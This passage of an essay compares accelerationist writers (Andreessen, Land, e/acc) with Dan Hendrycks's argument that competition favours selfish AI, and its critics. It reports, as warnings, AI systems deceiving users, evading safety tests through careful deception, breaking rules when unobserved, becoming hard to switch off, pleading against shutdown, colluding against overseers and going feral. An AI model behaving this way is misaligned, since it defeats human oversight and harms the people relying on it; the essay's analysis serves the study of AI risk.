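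Andreessen briefly offers a more general defence: "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution." He adds that he believes in evolution because he believes in life. But evolution has also eliminated the great majority of species that ever lived, and someone who values life can regret that.

Andreessen is less fatalistic than Land. He cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that technological advances speed up further advances, and defines accelerationism as a deliberate effort to make sure that this law holds. It is unclear why a law would need such an effort, just as it is unclear why Verdon's universe, which favours growth, would need a movement to help it. Near the end, though, Andreessen quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that people are responsible for it. Deutsch's view removes the puzzle, but it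 also leaves people free to slow down.

Andreessen's confidence that people "will always be the masters of technology" is harder to explain, because he also calls it "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from people by making decisions for them. He answers that abundance gives people more freedom than they lose. That may be so for a driver who lets a phone choose the route, but it would be much less reassuring if the decisions were about who owns the machines or what they are for.

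### What an hour of work is worth

Andreessen expects people to share in the gains mainly because of David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which Andreessen says "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology" in a properly free market. Ricardo, a nineteenth-century economist, saw that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

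Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or check 100 invoices, while a person can write one report or check 20 invoices. The machine is faster at both jobs, but its owner still has a reason to hire the person. If the person checks 20 invoices, the machine has 12 more minutes, enough to write four more reports.

The same figures imply a maximum wage. An hour of the person's work is worth 12 minutes of machine time, so if anyone can rent such a machine for $100 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $20 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the maximum falls to 20 cents. Ricardo's principle still holds at that wage, but it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that the person can live on the income. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something,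 but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Andreessen could reply that 20 cents will buy a lot, since he expects technology to make all physical goods as cheap as pencils. That is plausible for goods that need little besides labour and know-how. Food also needs land and energy, which the owners of machines will want for other purposes and can pay more for.

People without wages could live on dividends or state support. Andreessen accepts a welfare system for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". His promise to most people therefore depends on their having work.

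Andreessen appeals to 300 years in which better technology raised wages, and he is right about that period as a whole. Machines took over some tasks, and people moved to others that machines could not do. This pattern can continue only if such tasks remain, and his description of AI as a "universal problem solver" is a reason to doubt that they will.

He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while the rest goes to society. This is a good answer to the claim that inventors keep all the gains. But Nordhaus studied an economy whose buyers were people, or firms that ultimately sold to people. If machine-run firms came to trade mainly with one another, they could receive most of the other 98%.

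Energy raises the same problem of scarcity. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use nearly 10 kilowatts each. Eight billion people using energy at that rate would need about 80 trillion watts, and a thousand times as much would be about two-thirds of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nuclear power, which he recommends, would release all that energy as extra heat and warm the planet by more than 30°C. With the 50 billion people he hopes for, the heat would be about four times the absorbed sunlight. He expects people to settle other planets, and nearly all of this growth would have to happen there.

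### Land's joy and Andreessen's

Vincent Lê, the philosopher who defends much of Land's reasoning about intelligence, denies that Land and the technology industry hold the same view. He wrote most of his book *Unknown Lands* in 2017 and 2018, before the industry's interest in Land attracted much press attention, and published it in 2025. Andreessen ordered a copy, according to Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026).

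Lê restates the contrast in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in Aeon. He says the public now associates accelerationism mainly with white supremacists who hope to start a race war and technologists who expect something close to paradise, and that both groups have misunderstood it. In Lê's reading, Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, the habit of treating the universe as though it revolved around us. Around 1988 Land thought an insurrection against capitalism would do this best. By 1993 he had decided capitalism itself would do it better, because a machine far more intelligent than people would expose how limited human thought is.

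Land welcomes the outcome that Andreessen promises will not happen. In a later passage of the essay, quoted in Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), Lê says that the idea of nothing human surviving is "something joyous" for Land. In Land's view, people can contribute only by getting out of the way.

Land's recent interviews mostly support Lê. "The acceleration isn't progress," he told Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (The Spectator, October 2025), calling it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He also said that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that do not apply, and that the only agency people still have is "alignment", by which he means listening to the process and cooperating with it. AI researchers use that word for almost the reverse, the effort to make machines do what people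 want.

But Lê makes Land seem more consistent than he is by saying that Land has no interest in preserving any human population. In the Spectator interview, Land says he worries that mass immigration will destroy liberal societies, because "I like liberalism". Hurst describes Land's account on X as a morass of immigration and race-focused crime statistics and antisemitic theories. Someone who thought that nothing human mattered would have no reason to care who lives in England. Land seems to care a good deal about some groups in his politics, despite a philosophy in which people don't matter.

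The podcast Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism* is subtitled "Nick Land for Tech Bros", and many admirers of Land share its suspicion that Andreessen has watered him down. Andreessen can reasonably accept Land's description of a loop between commerce and technology without accepting his account of where it leads. But he then needs a reason why the loop will stop short of replacing people, and the main one he gives is his argument about wages. If that argument fails, he is unintentionally campaigning for the outcome Land predicts. Both men already want governments to stop restraining markets, and Land has expressed support for e/acc.

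### A party in San Francisco

Land met many of his Californian readers in person in February 2026, at a mansion reportedly owned by the founder of Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator. VICE described the evening in *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, whose title comes from Land's 2012 essay on neoreaction, *The Dark Enlightenment*. The host was Wolf Tivy, who had once told Land that people must keep the system serving human purposes. The guests included technology founders, podcasters and several small children.

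Land answered questions for about an hour on subjects such as simulation theory and the inevitability of death. Then he had his first meeting with Curtis Yarvin, the blogger whose attacks on democracy started neoreaction. Yarvin did most of the talking. Land said it would be "absolutely fantastic" to see the world shattered into a patchwork of microstates, but he didn't think anyone expected this soon. Later, Land and the musician Grimes held an impromptu conversation beside a fire pit and took questions from the guests.

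Some guests seemed to want something more cheerful. Justin Murphy, a podcaster who had helped bring Yarvin back into public life, complained that the two speakers were always so negative. "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!" he said. Murphy's mood was close to Andreessen's, but Land did not share it.

Tivy has since moved closer to Land. Il Giornale's *Illuminismo oscuro* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he advertised a lecture on "the problem of humanity" by promising on X to declare war on the human race. It describes his philosophy as giving up humanity as a moral standard.

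### Influence in Washington

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer was right at least about the politics, since the manifesto lists statism and socialism as enemies and calls for a militarily strong America.

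The e/acc label spread well beyond people who worked on AI. The New Atlantis attributes this to public worries about technology, which many technologists wanted to answer. Andreessen and Garry Tan, another prominent investor, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. In December 2023 President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned against the attitude she called "effective acceleration", and said, "You can't break things when you are talking about AI."

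By 2025 the politics had changed, and journalists were crediting Land with much of the change. Spike Art Magazine described him as "suddenly everywhere" and noted that the magazine Tablet had called him the most important name in Silicon Valley that Tablet's readers had never heard of. D'Ancona recounts that the occult researcher Conrad Flynn called him "huge in Silicon Valley" on Tucker Carlson's podcast. VICE says that his ideas have started to influence the policies of the most powerful people on Earth.

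There is good evidence that powerful people read Land. Andreessen names him in print, and discussed the thermodynamic roots of e/acc in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). Partners at Andreessen's firm, a16z, have talked about Land on its podcast, according to the firm. Sobchak describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. None of this shows that Land changed any decision.

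Andreessen also had ordinary reasons to change sides that didn't depend on a theory of machine intelligence. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to shift his support to Donald Trump. Lê mentions Andreessen's resentment of Democratic attempts to dictate terms to Silicon Valley.

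Land's influence on Yarvin is doubtful too. Il Giornale corrects a recent book that claims it, noting that Yarvin has always boasted of never having read Land. Land's 2012 essay was a response to Yarvin's blog, so the documented influence is Yarvin's on Land.

Lê makes the largest claim about the movement, that donations and constant meme-posting by e/acc-aligned figures helped return Trump to power in 2024, and that Trump rewarded them by announcing Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. The donations are real, but nobody knows how many votes the memes changed. OpenAI and its corporate partners were to fund Stargate, and OpenAI had been working with Microsoft on a data-centre project of that name since at least early 2024, months before the election.

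The technology industry's record in Washington can be traced through appointments, money and votes. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, as a senior policy adviser on AI. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. That August Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

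The industry also lost badly at least once. Its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it out. In December Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

The industry would probably have wanted all of this even if it had never heard of Land or thermodynamics. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, a hostile essay on the politics of large technology companies, warns against making too much of what the tech right says. He argues that many of the legal and technical instruments that far-right politicians now use took shape under earlier governments of both American parties. He also thinks that technology companies profit from fear of AI as well as from enthusiasm for it, so accelerationists are not the only people in the argument with a financial interest.

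E/acc may still have mattered by giving ordinary lobbying a moral tone. A company sounds less selfish if it asks for lighter rules to save lives or spread consciousness rather than to protect its profits, and its employees may find that request easier to believe in.

### Faith in markets and the cost of delay

Critics often describe accelerationism as faith in markets. The February 2026 paper on economic alignment faults accelerationists for trusting an old economic system with a new technology. Mother Jones calls e/acc "outcome neutral", meaning it treats whatever future the technology industry produces as the right one. This description fits Land better than Andreessen, who names the outcomes he wants, including cheap goods, long lives and many more people. Andreessen's faith is in markets as the means to these outcomes, and he says little about what would change his mind.

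For example, he writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", but his own career contains a counterexample. In the 1990s Microsoft used its dominance in operating systems to push aside the browser made by Netscape, which he co-founded. The American government sued, and the courts found that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly. Competition did eventually move Internet Explorer's users to better browsers, but too late for Netscape and after the courts had put limits on Microsoft.

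Andreessen also says he believes in open argument, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's preference for questions that can't be answered over answers that can't be questioned. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published a criticism of the manifesto.

Andreessen's strongest example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon proposed building 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country built only a small fraction of them. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand were part of the reason, but so were regulation and public fear. Coal filled much of the gap, and pollution from coal-fired plants has since killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Officials who blocked reactors were seldom blamed for those deaths, because nobody could name the victims. People who propose slowing a technology should count such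 losses.

Nuclear power is also one of the safest sources of electricity because its engineers take risk management so seriously, and "risk management" is one of the phrases on Andreessen's list. His example supports comparing the risks of building with the risks of not building, but it doesn't support ignoring the risks of building.

In his most quoted passage, Andreessen applies the argument to AI, saying that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". By the same reasoning, failing to prevent deaths from a dangerous AI would also be murder, so the word can't settle which policy is better. Estimating how many people would die under each policy might settle it. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths.

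That is a heavy toll, and many people who want to slow AI rarely mention it. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, before counting any future generations. A year's delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300.

An accelerationist can dispute this by arguing that delay might not lower the risk at all, if careless developers catch up in the meantime or nobody uses the extra year to make AI safer. They can also argue that the risk might be so close to zero that there is nothing to lower. Both are empirical claims about AI, and Andreessen offers no evidence for either. A pause that spared medical programs would also cause fewer deaths, so a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify it.

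## Dan Hendrycks's "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans": the same premises as a warning

Seven months before Andreessen promised that people would always be the masters of technology, Dan Hendrycks gave a reason to doubt it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In his 2023 paper, he argues that competition will probably produce AI systems that take control away from people. Land expects something close to this, but Hendrycks wants companies and governments to prevent it.

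### When spreading counts as selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in how AI develops. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build kind ones.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends this. Male lions often kill the cubs of other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Lions know nothing about genes, but a gene that made them care for every cub would soon die out. By this definition, an AI system that takes over someone's job is selfish even if it has no concept of a human being. The definition in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also covers an AI system that helps people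 build smarter successors that people understand less well.

This sense of "selfish" is too broad. It applies to anything that spreads by displacing something else, including light bulbs that put candle-makers out of business, so the claim that selection favours selfish AI is nearly true by definition. The warning depends on a further claim, that the systems which spread best will mislead people, resist them or harm them.

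### Why the bad ones might win

Hendrycks describes several ways this could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose a company runs two AI systems, one that staff can switch off in a minute and another that handles payroll, stock and customer accounts. When the company has to save money, it drops the one that is easy to switch off. If thousands of companies do the same, most of the systems left running will be hard to switch off.

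Looser rules can also help a system spread. An AI manager that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only tries to avoid getting caught. Suppose one decision in twenty offers an extra $1 million for breaking the law, with a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The looser manager gains an average of $500,000 from each of these offers, or $2.5 million over a hundred decisions. But if regulators caught 30% of offenders, the average fine would be $1.5 million, and breaking the law would lose money. Strictness can also be profitable, since a bank would rather lend to a firm that never cheats than to one that cheats whenever it is safe. So the argument is strongest where enforcement is weak and outsiders can't see which rules an AI system follows.

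People may also give up control gradually. A company checks its AI's advertisements for a year, finds nothing wrong and stops checking. Next it lets the AI plan whole campaigns, and later gives it a bank account and the power to hire. Rivals that keep checking everything have higher costs.

Armies face a harder choice. In Hendrycks's example, commanders think they run a 10% risk of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but they are certain to lose the war if only the enemy does. They might reasonably accept the 10% risk. If both sides accept it, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%. Both would prefer a war without such weapons, just as the fish farmers would prefer a clean lake.

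Hendrycks thinks competition has already been eroding safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Later systems taught themselves and performed better, so developers accepted them even though nobody fully understands how they work. This is good evidence that competition can lead developers to give up transparency, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

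Selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have gone hungry, and get fed in turn. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, because AI systems that surpassed us at everything would have little reason to trade favours with us. They might still gain something under Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, though perhaps not enough to keep anyone alive. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs are not related to us and so would lack that reason to help.

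Another hope is that smarter machines will be more moral. Hendrycks says this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that an AI that knew them would act on them. If each of these had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 34%.

### Defences with holes

Hendrycks proposes several defences and admits that each has weaknesses.

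Developers can give AI systems better goals, but good goals are hard to write. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine. It saved several more children before people realised that it was pushing them in. He suggests a safer kind of goal, a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories. If people think utilitarianism has a 40% chance of being right, it gets 40% of the seats. Utilitarian delegates, who want as much happiness as possible, might vote to replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. Kantian delegates, who think it wrong to use any reasoning being merely as a means, would refuse. The two groups might agree that people should not be replaced and should live well.

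Developers could also add an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks immoral actions. They could use other AI systems to search a model's inner workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks warns that an AI might come to believe its own flattering account of itself, as people do, in which case a test of its honesty would find nothing wrong.

Hendrycks also wants a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. In Hendrycks's version, AI systems and people form a coalition to restrain any AI that tries to dominate. The coalition works only while no single AI is stronger than the rest combined, and its AI members might collude against the people. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation and to make treaties to limit the risks.

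Hendrycks compares these measures to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. If three defences each miss 10% of dangerous systems, and their misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets through. But a system clever enough to evade one defence may evade the others, and then the figure could be closer to one in ten. The systems that get through are the ones people go on to copy.

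### Where the four positions part

Hendrycks has more in common with the accelerationists than most AI risk writers do. Like Verdon and Bayeslord, he draws on Fisher's theorem, which he uses to argue that a varied population of AI systems will adapt faster. Like Land, he thinks a machine obsessed with paperclips would lose to rivals without the obsession. He expects that if AI systems can edit their own values, those that value only fitness will win, which he calls "fitness convergence".

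Hendrycks's idea has the same weakness as Land's, because selection can't easily remove a paperclip maximizer that is clever enough to put off making paperclips.

| | Land | Verdon and Bayeslord | Alexander | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does selection act on machines? | Yes, as it acted on everything of value | Yes, mainly through markets | Yes, unless one machine wins early | Yes, because AI systems meet the three conditions |
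| What wins? | Intelligence that seeks more intelligence | Larger and smarter civilisations | Minds that care only about winning, or one machine with an arbitrary goal | AI systems that spread at people's expense |
| Can people stop it? | No | They can slow it, but shouldn't | Only with a controller above every competitor | Perhaps, with unprecedented cooperation |
| Does consciousness survive? | He makes little of the question | Yes, because "zombies" lose | Probably not | He leaves this open, but expects competition to erode pleasure, beauty and love |
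| Whose welfare counts? | Nobody's in particular; intelligence matters instead | That of intelligent or conscious beings of any kind | That of people, and of minds with human values | That of people, and of AI systems if they can suffer |
| What should people do? | Cooperate with the process | Speed it up and leave markets free | Build a superintelligence with human values | Reduce competition, regulate and combine many safeguards |

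Land and Hendrycks agree on a great deal, but they disagree about whether it would be good for the machines to win, and no observation could settle that. Land thinks the growth of intelligence is worth the loss of everything else, whereas Hendrycks thinks a world of machines that aim only to spread would have lost everything that made it worth having.

Land and Alexander are divided by the orthogonality thesis. But Hendrycks thinks competition would eliminate a paperclip maximizer, and he still warns about the outcome. So even if Land were right about paperclips, that alone would not be a reason to welcome whatever won.

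Hendrycks and e/acc disagree largely about facts. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks the main question is whether markets make AI behave well without outside help. Hendrycks argues that markets reward what buyers can see, and that an AI may seem more useful than it is.

E/acc and Alexander would both regret a universe without conscious minds, but they disagree about whether such minds would win. If someone showed that unconscious machines spread faster, Verdon would have a reason to change sides, but Land would not, because unlike e/acc he never promised that anyone would be there to enjoy the result.

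Alexander and Hendrycks want much the same future but disagree about how concentrated power should be. Alexander hopes that one machine with good values will become stronger than everybody else combined. Hendrycks's Leviathan would fail in that situation. Hendrycks expects many AI systems to improve gradually, and thinks a group of them with differing goals would plausibly be less risky than one very powerful machine.

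### Whose welfare counts?

Hendrycks replies to three people who have welcomed AI successors. Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, sees digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and believes that setting digital minds free would almost certainly turn out well. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber finds comfort in belonging to a "much grander scheme" that leads the universe towards complexity. Richard Sutton, another AI researcher, thinks superhuman AI will be "beyond good and bad".

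Hendrycks accuses them of confusing evolution with progress. He adds that haste makes no sense even by their own standards, because a slower start would lose them at most a few galaxies a year, far less than they would risk by rushing.

Hendrycks also argues that selection would be bad for the machines. Trees grow tall trunks mainly because their neighbours do, and if they all stayed short they would get the same light with far less wood. AI systems in constant competition might likewise spend most of their effort on attack and defence. If these systems could suffer, anyone who cared about them would have a reason to want less competition.

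Caring about machines doesn't require people to let machines replace them. Parents who care as much about their child as about themselves don't conclude that they should die so that the child can inherit their house.

The utilitarian delegates in Hendrycks's parliament have a better argument for replacement than Land does, because theirs doesn't depend on who wins. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a digital mind could be just as happy on 10 watts, the same power would sustain ten of them. Anyone who wants the greatest total happiness, and thinks it doesn't matter whose it is, has a reason to replace the person with the ten digital minds.

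A commenter on *Alignment and Succession the Ideology of Successionism*, another LessWrong post, defends a milder version with an analogy. The commenter would happily see one splendid forest replace several poor ones, without wanting to maximise anything. But people, unlike trees, have opinions about being replaced, and most want their children to inherit the world. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, points out that replacement would therefore come about mainly through force or trickery.

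Kulveit, who works on AI safety, also thinks people are not yet in a position to decide this. If humanity waits, it could still choose to hand over to machines once it is wiser, but extinction can't be reversed. The utilitarian should also value keeping both choices open, since nobody can yet tell whether the happy digital minds would feel anything.

Hendrycks wants to keep the conflict from arising. He recommends that for the next several decades people avoid building AI systems that can suffer and give AI systems no rights, since rights would limit people's power to choose which systems spread. Without a reliable test for suffering, though, a developer could unknowingly build a system that can suffer. Competition also works against these recommendations because, as Hendrycks notes, users are more likely to protect an AI that utters "ouch!" or pleads with them not to turn it off.

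### Dogs, potatoes and AI

*The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, raises an objection that threatens the accelerationists' argument as well as Hendrycks's. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. People have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Selfishness is usually an advantage in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses the broad meaning of "natural selection", which includes deliberate breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and then predicts the results of blind selection.

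For them, a species is domestic when people control its reproduction. Human developers made the decisions that led from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not copy itself and compete with other models in the wild. They accept that something domestic can be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could develop lethal AI. But the danger would then come from what the breeders wanted.

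If this is right, Hendrycks has no reason to expect power-hungry AI by default. Land can't present machine selection as a force beyond human choice, and Verdon and Bayeslord can't present its results as the will of the universe.

Hendrycks had answered part of this in an appendix. He argues that competition often leaves the people in charge little real choice about which systems to select, because a developer who picks the cautious system may lose to one who picks the bold system.

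Boudry and Friederich reply that some dangerous technologies became safer in competitive markets. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Hendrycks also uses aviation, noting that deaths on American commercial flights fell by 95% in twenty years, but he credits regulation. Both explanations are probably right, but they depend on the fact that nobody can hide a plane crash, whereas a model that quietly misleads its users leaves no such obvious evidence.

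Breeders also get unexpected results when they don't understand what they are breeding. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, and concede that AI's opacity puts developers in a similar position. But they see no reason why poor understanding would favour selfish systems in particular.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes a sharper reply from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait makes the cow or the maize harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, and greater intelligence matters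 more in a system that can write software, send messages and spend money.

The best reply to the domestication argument is that breeders can select only for what they notice. Suppose 100 AI systems deceive their users, 90 of them clumsily and 10 carefully. A safety test catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones, so 9 of each remain. A second round leaves about 9 in total, 8 of them careful, so the tests remove most of the deceptive systems but select for careful deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria.

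Boudry answers that laboratories respond to deception by retraining their models, and that newer models do better on tests of good behaviour. Retraining probably helps, but a model that deceived carefully would also score better, so we can't tell from the scores how much it helps.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI that hides its motives to survive must already want to survive, and selection was supposed to explain that desire. This is a fair objection to the scenario in which AI systems secretly plan to escape, but it does not apply to the simpler case in which a system tells people what they want to hear because that earns it more users. The domestication argument therefore weakens Hendrycks's prediction that AI will seek power more than his prediction that it will mislead people.

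Friederich and Boudry also doubt that blind selection will matter much in the future, since superintelligent machines would design their own successors. But Steve the fish farmer planned ahead too, and competitors who each act with foresight can still produce a result that none of them chose.

### If AI goes feral

Everyone in this dispute agrees that AI systems that copied themselves without human permission would be dangerous. Boudry considers selection a better reason to fear AI than the Omohundro drives. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls it "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". In Tierra, a digital world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, selection produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites.

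Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with Boudry about how close this is. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite themselves and keep the useful versions. Boudry answers that people still design the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. However, once a developer publishes an AI model, anyone can copy and alter it, and users with many different aims then do the selecting. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops, and argues that their varied tastes make a takeover by one selfish type less likely.

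Kulveit describes a case between artificial and natural selection. Some chatbot personas spread because they convince users that they are conscious and deserve protection. People copy these personas, but few would say they were breeding AI to win their sympathy.

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI systems hunting the wild ones, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In a footnote he allows an exception, the human hunters who wiped out several species of large animal late in the last ice age. This comparison is more worrying because one species was far more intelligent than the others. Boudry answers that feral AI would face tame AI as well as people, which is reassuring only if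 the tame systems are at least as capable.

### Who answered whom

Although the two sides have much in common, only some of the dates fit the idea that one side took the other's finished argument and reversed its conclusion.

The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in "Darwin Among the Machines" that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". As Boudry and Friederich recall, he expected machines to hold "the real supremacy" over the world. He ended by calling, perhaps not very seriously, for war on all machines, so people have warned against machine selection for at least as long as others have welcomed it.

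Land welcomed the machines in 1993, eleven years before Bostrom's paper on human evolution. Bostrom was answering the widespread belief that evolution tends towards better forms of life, not reversing Land's argument. In the 2010s Land reversed a warning in "Pythia Unbound", where he took the machine's side in a story that AI risk researchers had invented. Alexander then turned Land's welcome into a warning in 2014.

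E/acc came before Hendrycks's paper but after many other warnings about AI. The founding notes, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord published on 10 July 2022, include a list of replies to "AGI alarmists". In an online discussion on 3 March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos recalled that the founders had started out by "ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety" and had bonded over it. Hendrycks's paper appeared the same month. He names Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton, but not Land, Alexander or e/acc. Verdon answered Hendrycks on a podcast in December.

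So the two sides have been replying to each other, sometimes without naming each other, and neither side came up with the original argument that the other then reversed.

### Explaining why people welcome replacement

Kulveit calls the view that AI should replace humanity "successionism" and uses selection to explain its spread. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, yet nearly everyone wants to see themselves as heroes. Others grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete or fear ending up on the losing side. An idea that makes replacement seem noble or inevitable relieves these tensions, so it can spread whether or not it is true.

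Kulveit quotes the e/acc notes on what the universe favours, Moravec on machines as "mind children", and Sutton on the need to let AI grow up as children do. Hendrycks makes the related point that an idea can flourish while ruining the people who hold it. Nazism, for example, spread quickly and led to the deaths of millions of its adherents.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he says that his explanation doesn't address whether it is true. He is right to leave that question aside, since a belief can be true even if people hold it because they couldn't bear the alternative.

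An explanation like Kulveit's can still show that AI developers' support for replacement is not evidence that replacement is good. Suppose 30% of them would come to welcome it if it were good, and the same share would if it were terrible. The fact that 30% welcome it would then not be evidence either way. Their arguments would be as strong as before, and critics would still have to answer them.

Belief in AI catastrophe can also be explained by its psychological appeal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people like the belief because it gives them a feeling of secret, important knowledge. The commenter doubts that this explains what most careful people think about AI risk, and sees no better reason to accept Kulveit's explanation of successionism. Many people on both sides hold their views because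 they have thought about consciousness, value and the future.

Kulveit replies that successionism is a special case because it doesn't help anyone predict or build anything, and it draws on parts of philosophy where a clever person can find a profound-sounding reason for almost any position. People are therefore freer to believe what comforts them. This is a good reason for suspicion, though it applies equally to AI risk writers' value judgements. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. That is weaker evidence, since Land and Lê are both philosophers and welcome something very similar.

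Kulveit's account fits Verdon better than Land. Verdon was founding an AI chip company when he wrote the notes, and he had good reason to want a story in which building AI was heroic. Land, in 1993, was a philosophy lecturer who built nothing and offered his readers no comfort. Kulveit predicts that the tension is strongest among the people closest to advanced AI. A survey could test whether they are also the most likely to welcome replacement, but he doesn't cite one.
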